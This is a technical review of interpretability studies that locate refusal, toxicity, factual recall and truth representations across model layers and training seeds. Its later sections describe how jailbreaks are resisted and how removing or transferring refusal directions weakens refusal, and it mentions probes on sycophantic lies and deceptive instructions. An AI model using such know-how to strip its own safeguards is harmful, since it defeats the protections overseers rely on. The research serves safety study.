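Knowledge editing changes a small part of a model's weights to alter one behaviour. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, used it to make models refuse harmful requests that come wrapped in a jailbreak. Their method, DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring), first picks a layer to edit. It takes a safe response to such a request, usually a refusal, and an unsafe one that complies, and runs the model on both. The toxic layer is the one where the two vectors are furthest apart:

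$$\ell_{\text{toxic}} = \arg\max_{\ell}\,\lVert h_\ell^{\text{safe}} - h_\ell^{\text{unsafe}}\rVert_2$$

DINM then adjusts part of that layer's MLP until the safe response becomes likely. *DSCD* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same rule to a third family, Qwen. The table numbers layers from 0.

| Model | Number of layers | Toxic layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 32 | 28 for 1,147 of 1,350 test cases, otherwise 29 or 31 | 0.88–0.97 |
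| Mistral-7B | 32 | 31 in every case | 0.97 |
| Qwen2-7B Instruct | 28 | mostly 27 | 0.96 |

This location holds across three model families when measured by relative depth, but the rule used to find it may be the reason. The rule does not correct for vector length, and the vectors for two different texts can grow further apart in later layers, whatever the texts are about. Running the rule on pairs of harmless answers about unrelated subjects would show how much of the late peak has to do with safety.

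Wang and colleagues did try control layers. Their main comparison edits a randomly chosen layer. Safe responses, averaged over five tests, fell from 89% to 80% in Llama 2 and from 97% to 68% in Mistral. For Mistral they also report individual layers, and these show that the "random" layer behind the 68% was layer 0:

| Layer edited in Mistral-7B | Safe responses |
|---|---|
| None (only an added instruction in the prompt) | 71.6% |
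| 0 | 67.9% |
| 14 | 76.7% |
| 30 | 77.6% |
| 31, the toxic layer | 96.6% |

Only the toxic layer, which is the last one, stands out in these results. Layer 30, right next to it, did hardly better than layer 14. Wang and colleagues instead read the results as a steady improvement towards the toxic layer. An edit to the last layer acts on the output words with no later layer to dilute it, which could explain the jump even if that layer has no special role in toxicity.

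A high rate of safe responses can also come from a damaged model. *Adaptive Detoxification* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared replies to harmless instructions before and after DINM's edit, on a scale where 100 means the same content. The score was 66 for an instruction-tuned Mistral, 14 for Llama 2 and 4 for Llama 3 8B. The edited Llama 3 refused ordinary questions and repeated itself. An evaluation that checks only for unsafe content counts such replies as successes.

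Lu and colleagues instead chose their layer by training a classifier at every layer to separate harmful from harmless prompts. The classifier worked best at layers 10 to 15 in all three 32-layer models. Their method edits a copy of the MLP weights at the best layer and uses the copy only when the classifier detects harm. When they removed the classifier and left the edit always on, Llama 3 responded safely to 99.3% of new attacks, compared with 99.4% with DINM, and the quality of its ordinary replies fell almost as much. An edit in the middle of the network can therefore produce about as many safe responses as DINM's.

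Dong and colleagues argue that using one toxic layer for a whole response is too coarse, so their method picks additional layers for each token. But when they fixed the toxic layer in advance for each model and searched fewer of the other layers, the average rate of safe responses fell by only 1 to 4 percentage points. The layer can therefore be reused for new prompts to the same model. Neither 2025 paper tested a model above 8 billion parameters or compared two sizes of one family.

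### Offensive words and harmful answers

A calm, polite explanation of where to sell stolen art is harmful but contains no offensive words. A base model that continues an insulting sentence with another insult is toxic, even though there was no request to refuse. Refusal and toxicity are also decided at different points in the text. Refusal depends largely on the request and the first few words of the answer, while an offensive word can come up at any token. Wang and colleagues note that their "toxic regions" differ from those of Lee, Bai and colleagues.

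They trained a toxicity probe on rude comments, as Lee, Bai and colleagues had done, and used it to examine the weights that DINM had edited in Mistral. The weights' similarity to the probe fell by only 2.72%, while safe responses to new attacks rose from 47% to 97%, which shows that the two are only loosely connected.

Llama 2 7B is the one model in which researchers have located all of these things:

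| What the researchers located | Version | Layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best detection of harmful prompts (Lu and colleagues) | chat | 10–15 | 0.31–0.47 |
| Source of the best refusal direction (Arditi and colleagues) | chat | 14 | 0.44 |
| Leading toxic neurons (Lee, Bai and colleagues) | base | 15, 19, 24 | 0.47–0.75 |
| Largest distance between safe and unsafe responses (Wang and colleagues) | chat | 28, 29, 31 | 0.88–0.97 |

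Both the methods and the behaviours differ, so the table can't show that toxicity and refusal occupy separate layers. It does show the risk of borrowing a location from one paper for another because both use the word "toxic". Someone who looked for the source of offensive language at DINM's layer 28 would be searching above all three leading toxic neurons.

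## Factual recall and truthfulness across model families and sizes

Researchers have tested claims about factual recall on more models than claims about toxicity. The original experiments used BERT and GPT-2 XL, which are several generations old, and later work has repeated some of them on Llama, Qwen and mixture-of-experts models. Researchers have studied truthfulness in separate experiments, looking at different tokens and mostly different models.

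### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, proposed that a handful of MLP neurons express each fact. They studied BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in a missing word and, unlike GPT models, reads the text on both sides of it. For a query such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", they gave each neuron the score

$$\text{Attr}(w)=\bar w\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha\bar w)}{\partial w}\,d\alpha$$

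Here $\bar w$ is the neuron's normal activation, and $P$ is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron takes a given value. Keeping only the neurons that scored highly across several wordings of the same fact left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact out of 36,864, most of them in the topmost layers.

Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Zeroing neurons chosen only for being active lowered it by 1.5%. But this test partly repeats the selection, because the integral used to select each neuron equals $P(\bar w)-P(0)$, the probability lost when that neuron alone is set to zero. Dai and colleagues' test on new text from the web is better evidence. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 on sentences that contained both the subject and the (hidden) answer, and 0.019 on sentences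 that contained only the subject.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, ran the same search on grammar. In BERT, the search found one neuron in layer 9 for every word pair with "these" or "those". It found another, in layer 10, for 93% of pairs with "this" and 75% with "that". The search also finds facts in these top layers, so finding a fact's neurons there doesn't show that the layers specialize in facts. Suppressing the layer 9 neuron also made "scattered" less likely, a word that often precedes plural nouns but doesn't require one. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons hold patterns of word use, not knowledge.

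They also object that the neurons have little effect on the final answer. Suppressing them changed at most 5.2% of the model's grammatical choices, and in earlier tests they cite, attempts to change a fact through its neurons succeeded between 2% and 48% of the time. This objection is weaker, because a model with backup routes would also keep most of its answers. The grammar result is harder to rebut because it is the control the original work lacked.

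### Causal tracing and the stages of recall

Dai and colleagues placed facts near the top of the network, while Meng and colleagues placed them around layer 15 of 48 in GPT-2 XL. They disagree partly because they looked at different tokens. Dai and colleagues examined the position of the missing word, where the model produces its answer, while Meng and colleagues found the layer 15 peak at the last token of the subject. Later layers also matter in GPT-2 XL. Restoring attention outputs at the last word of the prompt, in ten layers centred on layer 32, recovered about 8 percentage points of the answer's probability, slightly more than restoring MLP outputs at the subject did.

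Meng and colleagues inferred from these two sites that MLPs in the middle layers add stored information about the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. Their claim was about a band of layers. Restoring the MLP output of one layer had almost no effect, and the peak effect of 6.6 points came from restoring ten layers together, roughly layers 13 to 22. They also conjectured that any MLP in the middle range could store any fact.

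Their traces of four other models, from GPT-2 Medium with 334 million parameters to GPT-NeoX with 20 billion, also showed that MLPs mattered at the subject's last token, but the peak layers differed. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention in the first layers mattered more than in GPT-2. Meng and colleagues suggest this is because these models have fewer layers in which to process a name. The pattern is also an average, and some facts don't follow it. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was the first word, "Windows". Niu and colleagues found many facts whose traces show no clear division between early MLPs and late attention, and the division disappeared when they traced grammar.

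*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) divided recall into three stages, using about 1,200 facts for each of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

1. The model enriches the subject. By the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 words that the vector at the subject's last token most favours are words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. For "Iron Man" they include "Marvel" and "Stark". Cancelling ten consecutive early MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL cut this share by about 88%, while cancelling attention outputs cut it by less than 30%.
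2. The relation, such as "is owned by", reaches the last position. Blocking attention from that position to the words outside the subject lowered the answer's probability by 35–45%.
3. Attention extracts the answer from the enriched subject. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60%. For 68% of the facts in GPT-2 XL, some layer's attention output at the last position had the answer as its top word. MLP outputs did so for 31%.

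The third stage complicates the claim that MLPs store facts. An attention head's own weights linked the subject to the answer in 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, most of these heads were in layers 24 to 45. So even in the model behind the original claim, some factual knowledge seems to be stored in attention weights in the upper half of the layers. These figures are approximate because Geva and colleagues treated the heads' inputs as plain word embeddings, when the heads actually receive vectors that earlier layers have already changed.

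### Seventeen models

Choe and colleagues made the widest comparison, testing 17 models from 124 million to 14 billion parameters on 100 facts that each model recalled correctly. They applied three tests at the subject's last token. The restoring test is causal tracing, done separately for attention and MLP outputs. The severing test starts from a restored run, switches one kind of module back to its corrupted output, and measures how much of the recovery disappears. The knockout test is their five-layer ablation. It counts how many of the subject's top 50 words still relate to the subject, much as Geva and colleagues did, but also accepts near-synonyms.

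| Models | Restoring points to | Severing points to | Knockout points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (four sizes), GPT-J | early MLPs; in GPT-2 Large, early attention too | early MLPs | early MLPs in most |
| Llama 3 (1B, 3B, 8B) | early MLPs | early MLPs | early MLPs in 1B and 8B, early attention in 3B |
| Qwen2.5 (five sizes) | early attention and early MLPs | early MLPs | early attention in most |
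| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen (1.5B, 7B, 14B) | early attention and early MLPs | early MLPs | early attention in 1.5B, both in 14B, unclear in 7B |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama (8B) | early MLPs | early MLPs | early MLPs |

The layers that Choe and colleagues call early overlap with those that Meng and colleagues call middle, since layer 15 of GPT-2 XL is at a relative depth of only 0.31.

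The DeepSeek models are distilled, meaning that they are existing Qwen and Llama models trained further on another model's output, so the comparison covers three families rather than four. Eight of its 17 models are Qwen models or built on them. Each DeepSeek model resembled the model it was built on, which is evidence about further training but not independent evidence about architecture.

To measure how far the effects gather in a few layers, Choe and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, better known as a measure of income inequality:

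$$G=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j |A_i-A_j|}{2L\sum_i A_i}$$

$A_i$ is the restoring effect of layer $i$, and $L$ is the number of layers. With four layers, $G$ is 0 if their effects are equal and 0.75 if one layer has the whole effect. With more layers, the maximum approaches 1. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and its DeepSeek copy, the attention effects were concentrated in the fourth layer of 28, while in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B they were spread more evenly. The coefficient measures only how unequal the effects are, so a module's effects can be highly concentrated even if the module contributes little.

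### Why severing disagrees with restoring in Qwen

If recall in Qwen depends on attention in one early layer, severing that layer should remove much of the recovery. Choe and colleagues severed the most concentrated layers of each module and found the opposite:

| Model | Recovery lost, attention severed | Recovery lost, MLP severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
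| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this test, attention matters most in GPT-2 XL and least in the Qwen-based models. Choe and colleagues attribute the conflict to a weakness of severing. They argue that information that normally passes through one attention layer can reach the token through another, but an MLP works on each token separately, so severing it stops the computation directly. They therefore used the knockout test, which blocks a module's output completely. Blocking early attention in Qwen caused a large drop, and they conclude that Qwen relies more on early attention than on MLPs.

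The knockout result is better evidence that attention plays a role than it is for that ranking. The knockout experiment measures whether the model gathers words about the subject, not whether it gives the right answer. Its result also doesn't overturn the severing result, in which Qwen lost over four fifths of the recovery without its MLPs. Both results would make sense if early attention brings in information about the subject and the MLPs turn it into facts. Restoring the attention output would then help because the MLPs still run, and severing attention would do little if the restored vector already held what attention had brought in.

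One version of this explanation is that early attention assembles names that span several tokens. Choe and colleagues tested this with 100 facts whose subjects are each a single token. Early attention still stood out more in the Qwen-based models than in GPT-2 XL, so assembling names can't be the whole explanation. They also compared MLP width, number of attention heads, attention type and vocabulary size, and none of these separates the Qwen models from the others. Llama and Qwen, for example, use the same type of attention.

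All the restoring tests used noise, which gives a much sharper MLP peak in GPT-2 XL than swapping names does. Because none swapped names, part of the difference between Qwen and GPT could come from how each family reacts to noise.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, traced two mixture-of-experts models, in which a router chooses the MLPs, or experts, that process each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and uses eight per token, while Mixtral-8x7B has eight and uses two. They added noise to the subject of each fact, restored one layer's combined expert output, and measured the logit difference between the true answer and a false one. They chose the layer using 128 facts and tested it on another 128.

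| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer chosen | 44 of 48 (0.92) | 19 of 32 (0.59) |
| Gain from restoring the layer | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Gain from restoring the chosen expert alone | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Chosen expert's gain minus that of other active experts | +0.40 | −0.18 |

In Qwen3, restoring one expert's output produced about half of the layer's effect. The same expert's output from a different fact did not have this benefit, so the output carried something specific to the fact, but restoring it never made the true answer the model's first choice. In Mixtral, the chosen expert did worse than the other active expert, but the pair the router picked did better than random pairs from the same layer, by 0.30 on average. The effect is therefore best located in a single expert in Qwen3 and in a combination of experts in Mixtral. It is also not confined to layer 19, since layer 21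 did slightly better on the second set of facts.

These layers can't be compared with layer 15 of GPT-2 XL because the experiment restored outputs only at the last position of the prompt. This is the late site, where Meng and colleagues found that attention dominates. The experiment doesn't show whether experts at the subject's last token play the same role as early MLPs in dense models. The two models also have different training data and tokenizers and were tested on different facts, so the contrast between them can't be attributed to the number of experts.

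### The layers where truth becomes readable

Marks and Tegmark looked for representations of truth in three sizes of Llama 2. They gave the model labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", and patched in activations from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Patching shifted the model's answer towards TRUE for three groups of activations. The first was over the city's name, the second over the statement's last word and full stop, and the third at the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. Marks and Tegmark took the second group to represent whether the whole statement was true.

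In the 13B model they read the truth direction at layer 15 of 40, the highest layer in that middle group. They don't name the layer they used for the 7B and 70B models, but say that choosing any layer from the early-middle to the late-middle made little difference. The token where the information gathered varied more across sizes. In the two smaller models it was the full stop, but in the 70B model this held for statements about cities and not for Spanish translations.

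The direction also changes from layer to layer. In the early layers of the 13B model, true and false statements separated in one direction for plain sentences ("The city of Paris is in France") and in the opposite direction for negated ones. The two directions were at right angles around layer 12 and aligned later. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found the same sequence in Llama-3.1-8B. Their probe for plain statements was nearly perfect from layer 4, but it mislabelled almost every negated statement in layers 4 to 10, an error that disappeared in the middle layers.

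A little algebra connects the two observations. Suppose truth shifts the vector by $\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{p}$ in plain statements and by $\mathbf{g}-\mathbf{p}$ in negated ones, where $\mathbf{g}$ is a general truth direction and $\mathbf{p}$ reverses with "not". Then

$$(\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{p})\cdot(\mathbf{g}-\mathbf{p})=\lVert\mathbf{g}\rVert^2-\lVert\mathbf{p}\rVert^2$$

The two shifts point in broadly opposite directions when the part that reverses, $\mathbf{p}$, is longer than the general part, $\mathbf{g}$. They are at right angles when the lengths match, and they align as $\mathbf{g}$ becomes dominant. In Llama-3.1-8B, $\mathbf{p}$ explained 38% of the truth-related variation at layer 7 and $\mathbf{g}$ about 10%. Each explained about 33% at layer 12, and by layer 16 $\mathbf{g}$ explained more. Bürger and colleagues had earlier studied only layer 12 and described truth as two-dimensional,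 which Poulis and colleagues consider a passing stage.

Two later papers locate related properties at similar depths. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* concerns the "True" or "False" answer a model is about to give, which differs from the truth when the model is instructed to deceive. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) chose the layer where probes transferred best between kinds of truth.

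| What the researchers located | Model | Layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of a statement, at its full stop (Marks and Tegmark) | Llama 2 13B | 15 of 40 | 0.38 |
| General truth direction overtaking the one that reverses (Poulis and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B | 12–16 of 32 | 0.38–0.50 |
| The model's own True or False answer (*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025)) | Llama-3.1-8B | about 14 of 32 | 0.44 |
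| The same | Gemma-2-9B | about 21 of 42 | 0.50 |
| Best transfer between kinds of truth (Ying and colleagues) | Llama-3.3-70B | 33 of 80 | 0.41 |

These locations agree far better than those for refusal, even in the 70B model. Some of the agreement arises because probes for simple facts stay accurate over a wide range of layers. The results are less tidy for individual neurons. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) found the value vectors that best predict truthfulness in both the middle and the final layers of every model it examined.

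### How far a truth direction generalizes

Marks and Tegmark concluded that a general truth direction emerges as models get larger. In the 7B model, comparisons of numbers clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false statements separated along opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", and in the 70B model they separated along the same direction for both. Poulis and colleagues tested two Llama and two Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In all four, probes transferred well among plain, negated and joined statements about cities. So parameter count alone doesn't determine whether a model has a general truth direction, although statements about cities may be easier than comparisons of numbers.

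In all four models, probes stopped transferring well when the task required counting. A probe could judge "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", which requires only two lookups, but did poorly when the model had to count matches in a list of five. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on the two-city task scored 0.57 on the five-city task, close to chance (0.5). A probe trained on the five-city task itself scored 0.82, so the model did represent the information, but along a different direction. Truth also became readable in later layers for counting and arithmetic than for simple facts, so the "truth layer" depends on the statements used to find it.

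Ying and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-3.3-70B and repeated their key tests on smaller Llama and Qwen models. Probes transferred well among five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. They scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model drops its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each, including the sycophantic lies. The probes that failed to transfer had therefore missed a general truth direction that the model does have.

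The angle between two probes can mislead for a similar reason. The probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine similarity of −0.8, so they look almost opposed. But if the activations have a variance of 1 along the first axis and only 0.01 along the second, the second coordinate hardly affects either probe's output. Ying and colleagues weight the similarity by variance, which gives (1 − 0.09)/(1 + 0.09), or 0.83, for these probes. Across their datasets, the weighted measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

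It is less certain whether models use the general direction. Marks and Tegmark took a direction from statements about cities and added it to false statements about Spanish words. On a scale where 1 means the model treats the false statements as confidently as true ones, the effect was 0.77 in the 13B model and 0.58 in the 70B model. But a direction derived from likely and unlikely text, rather than true and false statements, scored 0.70 and 0.68. They suggest this is because true translations are also the likely ones. Deriving the truth direction from negated statements as well raised its scores to 0.85 and 0.81, so some of the effect seems specific to truth. In Llama-3.3-70B, steering along directions specific to one kind of truth improved the model's answers, while steering along the general direction made them slightly worse.

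### What is particular to GPT-style models

The claim that early MLPs contribute to recall at the subject's last token has held up best. It held in restoring and severing experiments on GPT, Llama and Qwen models, and changed little with size from 124 million to 20 billion parameters. The claim applies to MLPs in roughly the first half of the network, not to a specific layer, because the peak layer moved even between sizes of GPT-2.

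The small role of attention at that token is the part that doesn't generalize. Qwen is the clearest exception, but GPT-2 Large, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX also differ from GPT-2 XL to some degree, so the split isn't simply between GPT models and all others. None of these studies traced all three stages of recall outside GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Choe and colleagues tested only the first stage in other families, and the mixture-of-experts experiment examined only the end of the prompt.

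The direction for truthfulness is found at a similar relative depth in Llama and Gemma, and in models of up to 70 billion parameters, but researchers have to find it again for each model and check it on each kind of statement. To locate factual recall in a new dense model, it is reasonable to start with the first half of the layers at the subject's last token, and to test attention and MLPs separately with more than one method. The layers found this way may not be the best ones to edit.

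## Training the same model again from a new random seed

Models from different families differ in size, design and training data. Training the same model twice, with only the random seed changed, removes those differences. If a behaviour still appears in a different layer of the second model, its location depends partly on chance.

### What a seed fixes

A seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator, so the same seed produces the same random choices. In pretraining, these choices set the weights a model starts with and the order it reads the data in. Post-training has its own seed, which sets the order of its examples. Two runs with the same seeds can still differ, because graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order each time, and the small rounding differences grow as training goes on.

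van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, released nine new pretraining runs for each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. With the originals, that makes 50 runs. Within each size, the runs reached similar accuracy on standard tests and learned at much the same pace. The only two outliers, both at the largest size, had sudden jumps in training loss. Agreement on individual multiple-choice answers was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5. Probes for grammar and meaning worked about equally well in every run, but they read a learned mixture of all the layers. Their success doesn't show that the information stayed at one depth.

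*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the probabilities that five training runs of each model size gave to every possible next token. The runs grew less alike between about 250 and 2,000 training steps, when they began to use context, even though each was getting better at predicting text. The larger models then slowly became more alike again, but the smallest did not. On rare tokens, the runs differed more at the end of training than at the start.

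### The same information in rotated coordinates

A direction is a list of numbers, and two runs can give the positions in that list different meanings. Suppose $R$ rotates every residual vector $h$ in a model, and the weights $W$ that read from the residual stream change to match:

$$(WR^{\top})(Rh)=Wh$$

If the weights that write to the residual stream rotate their output by a rotation $R$, and the weights that read from it first apply $R^{\top}$ to undo the rotation, each layer receives the same input as before and the model produces the same text. Whether this is exact depends on how the model normalizes its vectors. There is little reason to expect training to favor one set of coordinates over another.

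In the earlier two-number example, true statements averaged (3, 1) and false ones (1, 1), which gave a truth direction of (2, 0). A second run could hold the same information rotated by 90 degrees, so that $(x, y)$ becomes $(-y, x)$. Its averages would be (−1, 3) and (−1, 1), and its truth direction would be (0, 2). The cosine similarity between the two directions would be 0, although both runs separate true from false equally well. A probe from the first run uses only the first number, which in the second run averages −1 for both kinds of statement. Rotating the second run's vectors back would make the directions identical.

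Raw cosine similarity between directions from separate runs can't show whether the runs share a feature, because one run's vectors may be rotated relative to the other's. Random directions are also nearly at right angles when vectors have hundreds of numbers. But a rotation doesn't move vectors to a different layer, so researchers can still compare layer numbers between runs.

A researcher can undo an unknown rotation by running both models on the same text and finding the rotation that brings one set of activations closest to the other. McCann (2026) did this for nine seeds of Pythia-70m in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*. Without the rotation, a sparse autoencoder trained on one seed reconstructed other seeds' activations from layer 2 onwards less accurately than using their average every time would have. With one fitted rotation per pair of models, it captured 85–99% of the variance. The fitted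 rotations looked statistically like random ones.

Good reconstruction is only weak evidence that the features match. In a small toy model, McCann found that an autoencoder also captured 94–98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. A stricter test is whether each of the autoencoder's components is active on the same tokens in both seeds. In Pythia-70m, the average correlation rose from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44 after rotation, so rotation accounts for only part of the difference between runs.

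McCann also took three steering vectors from layer 3 of one Pythia-70m seed, for sentiment, choice of name and size of number, and added them unchanged to other seeds. They did not transfer properly, and changed the other seeds' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the original seed's. This measures the size of the change but not whether it went the intended way, so the larger effect may just be disruption.

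### Attention heads across runs

Attention patterns avoid the problem of coordinates, because they record how much each token attends to each earlier one, and the tokens are the same in every run. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, used them to compare runs of 26 small GPT-style architectures. They trained each architecture with 2, 4 or 8 layers 50 times, and each with 12 layers five times. A head $h$ in run $m$ received the score

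$$S_h=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\neq m}\max_{j}\ \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\cos\big(A_h^{m}(p),\,A_j^{n}(p)\big)$$

Here $A(p)$ is a head's attention pattern on prompt $p$, $P$ is the set of prompts, $N$ is the number of runs, and $j$ ranges over the heads in the same layer of run $n$. The score is therefore the average similarity between the head and its best match in each other run. If the best matches in two other runs scored 0.9 and 0.5, the head's score would be 0.7.

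Stability was generally lowest near the middle of the 8- and 12-layer models. In one 8-layer model, the average stability score was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. When Bali and colleagues allowed matches between heads in different layers, the best match for most heads was still at the same depth, but middle-layer heads matched heads in neighbouring layers more often.

A score of 0.70 is weaker evidence of a match than it seems, because even unrelated heads are somewhat similar. Attention weights are never negative, and in every head the first token can attend only to itself. This shared first entry counts for more in short prompts, which may partly explain why scores fell as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. The dip in the middle layers may also be partly an artefact, because heads in the first and last layers resemble others in the same layer and so are easier to match.

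Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each training step, made heads clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and had almost no effect on how well the models predicted text. A training setting that users would never notice can therefore affect whether a finding about a head replicates.

The residual stream was more similar across runs than the heads were. Bali and colleagues measured the residual stream's similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which checks whether two models arrange the same inputs in a similar pattern, ignoring rotations. They used a measure with a different scale for the heads, so the size of the gap between heads and residual stream means little.

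Many refusal claims concern the middle layers, where attention heads were least stable across seeds. In the models with up to 34 billion parameters described earlier, the refusal direction came from a relative depth of 0.38 to 0.65. This instability is a reason to distrust claims about individual heads at those depths. It matters less for claims about refusal directions, which lie in the residual stream, or about MLP weights. The largest model that Bali and colleagues trained had 124 million parameters, and none of their models had learned to refuse.

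The layer in which a head performs a given function can also differ by one between seeds. *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) studied how Pythia-14M, a six-layer model, uses context to settle the meaning of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". The head that attends most from "lamb" to the word before it was in the third layer (relative depth 0.33) in about half of nine seeds and in the fourth (0.50) in the others. In every seed, the largest changes in attention came between training steps 1,000 and 2,000.

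In the original release, disabling two such heads harmed the model's handling of ambiguous words more than disabling two others in the same layer. Rivière and Trott did not repeat this test on the nine seeds, so it is unknown whether the heads matter equally in each.

The split between the third and fourth layers matches the one Trott found for previous-token heads. Those heads also formed at a consistent time, after about 2 billion tokens of training in all four Pythia sizes tested. The two findings may not be independent, because both papers may describe the same heads in the same nine seeds. When Rivière and Trott inserted "sort of" between "friendly" and "lamb", one of their two main heads attended to "of", so it was largely a previous-token head.

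### The same safety training on 75 pretraining runs

None of the models above had learned to refuse. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) started from 75 base models with 1 billion parameters each, from three pretraining runs on each of 25 data sets. The researchers gave every base model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. They then collected 20 answers from each model to each of 3,212 harmful prompts written to get around refusal.

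For each prompt, they recorded the share of a model's answers that were not refusals, and then correlated these shares between models. Twenty answers give only a rough estimate, so even identical models would not correlate perfectly. They corrected for this noise with

$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

where $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ measure how well each model's results agree with themselves when split into two halves.

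| What two models share | Average corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Pretraining data, but not the run | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

The order was the same for all 25 data sets. On one data set, Chang and colleagues also found the gap between the first two rows in models with 150 million and 300 million parameters, and again after replacing the safety data. The correlation of 0.811 partly reflects prompts that are easy or hard for every model. When Chang and colleagues adjusted for this on 1,212 of the prompts, the gap between copies of one run and separate runs widened from 0.210 to 0.525.

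The data set accounted for 49% of the variation between models in how often they failed to refuse, the pretraining run for 32%, and the order of the safety examples for 19%, though these shares are imprecise.

Copies agree because they descend from the same training run, and sharing a seed number explains little of that agreement. Chang and colleagues pretrained one model twice more from its original seed, and the resulting runs correlated at only 0.844, much closer to the correlation between separate seeds than to that between copies. Sharing only the starting weights or only the data order made no detectable difference (0.822 in both cases, compared with 0.823 when runs shared neither).

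The automatic judge often mistook refusals for compliance, which inflated the average rate of failure to refuse from an estimated 0.28 to 0.53. If it repeated the same mistakes on similar answers, it could also have exaggerated the agreement between copies. Two authors therefore labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand. With their labels, the gap shrank from 0.203 to 0.156.

### Where the retrained models hold refusal

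An appendix to the same paper contains the closest direct test of whether refusal stays in the same layer across seeds. Chang and colleagues applied the method of Arditi and colleagues to three pretraining runs of a 16-layer model on one data set, with four safety-trained copies of each.

| Pretraining run | Layer that gave the best refusal direction, in each copy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9, 9, 9, 10 |
| 2 | 9, 11, 9, 11 |
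| 3 | 10, 11, 10, 10 |

All twelve layers fall between a relative depth of 0.56 and 0.69. Copies of run 2 differ by two layers, as much as any two models from different runs, so the table gives no evidence that a new pretraining seed shifts refusal to a different layer. The table is also weaker evidence of stability than it seems. The selection rule allowed no layer above 11. Layer 11 was selected in three models, and a later layer might have been selected without that limit. In five models, no candidate met all the usual criteria, and Chang and colleagues had to drop one criterion.

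They also tested all the models with a single layer and token position, taken from one run. In runs 2 and 3, removing the direction found there weakened refusal at least 89% as much, by their figures, as using the location selected for each model. In run 1, it weakened refusal only about a third as much. The fixed location was in layer 11, while for most of run 1's copies the selected layer was 9, but the token position differed too, so the layer may not be the cause.

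The directions behaved as the rotation account predicts. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.947 between copies of one run and −0.021 between different runs, where its absolute value never exceeded 0.046. A direction taken from a copy of the same run weakened refusal about as much as the model's own direction did, while one taken from another run had almost no effect. The disruption that McCann saw with steering vectors did not appear.

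After a rotation fitted to the two models' activations, the direction borrowed from the other model had on average 90% of the effect of the model's own direction, and it passed a test specified in advance in 11 of the 12 models. With a rotation fitted to mismatched prompts, it had 4% of the effect. Chang and colleagues do not claim that the rotated direction is the same one the model uses, because its effect did not correlate with how closely it aligned with the model's own directions. For run 1, the alignment also depended heavily on the fixed formatting tokens that surround every prompt.

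Activations at a later layer better explained why runs refuse different prompts. For each prompt, Chang and colleagues measured how far each model's activations lay along its own refusal direction, and tested whether the run with the higher value also refused more often. Across 72 pairs of runs on 24 other data sets, the correlation was 0.306 at layer 11 and 0.575 at layer 13. The two measurements also used different tokens, so depth may not explain the whole difference.

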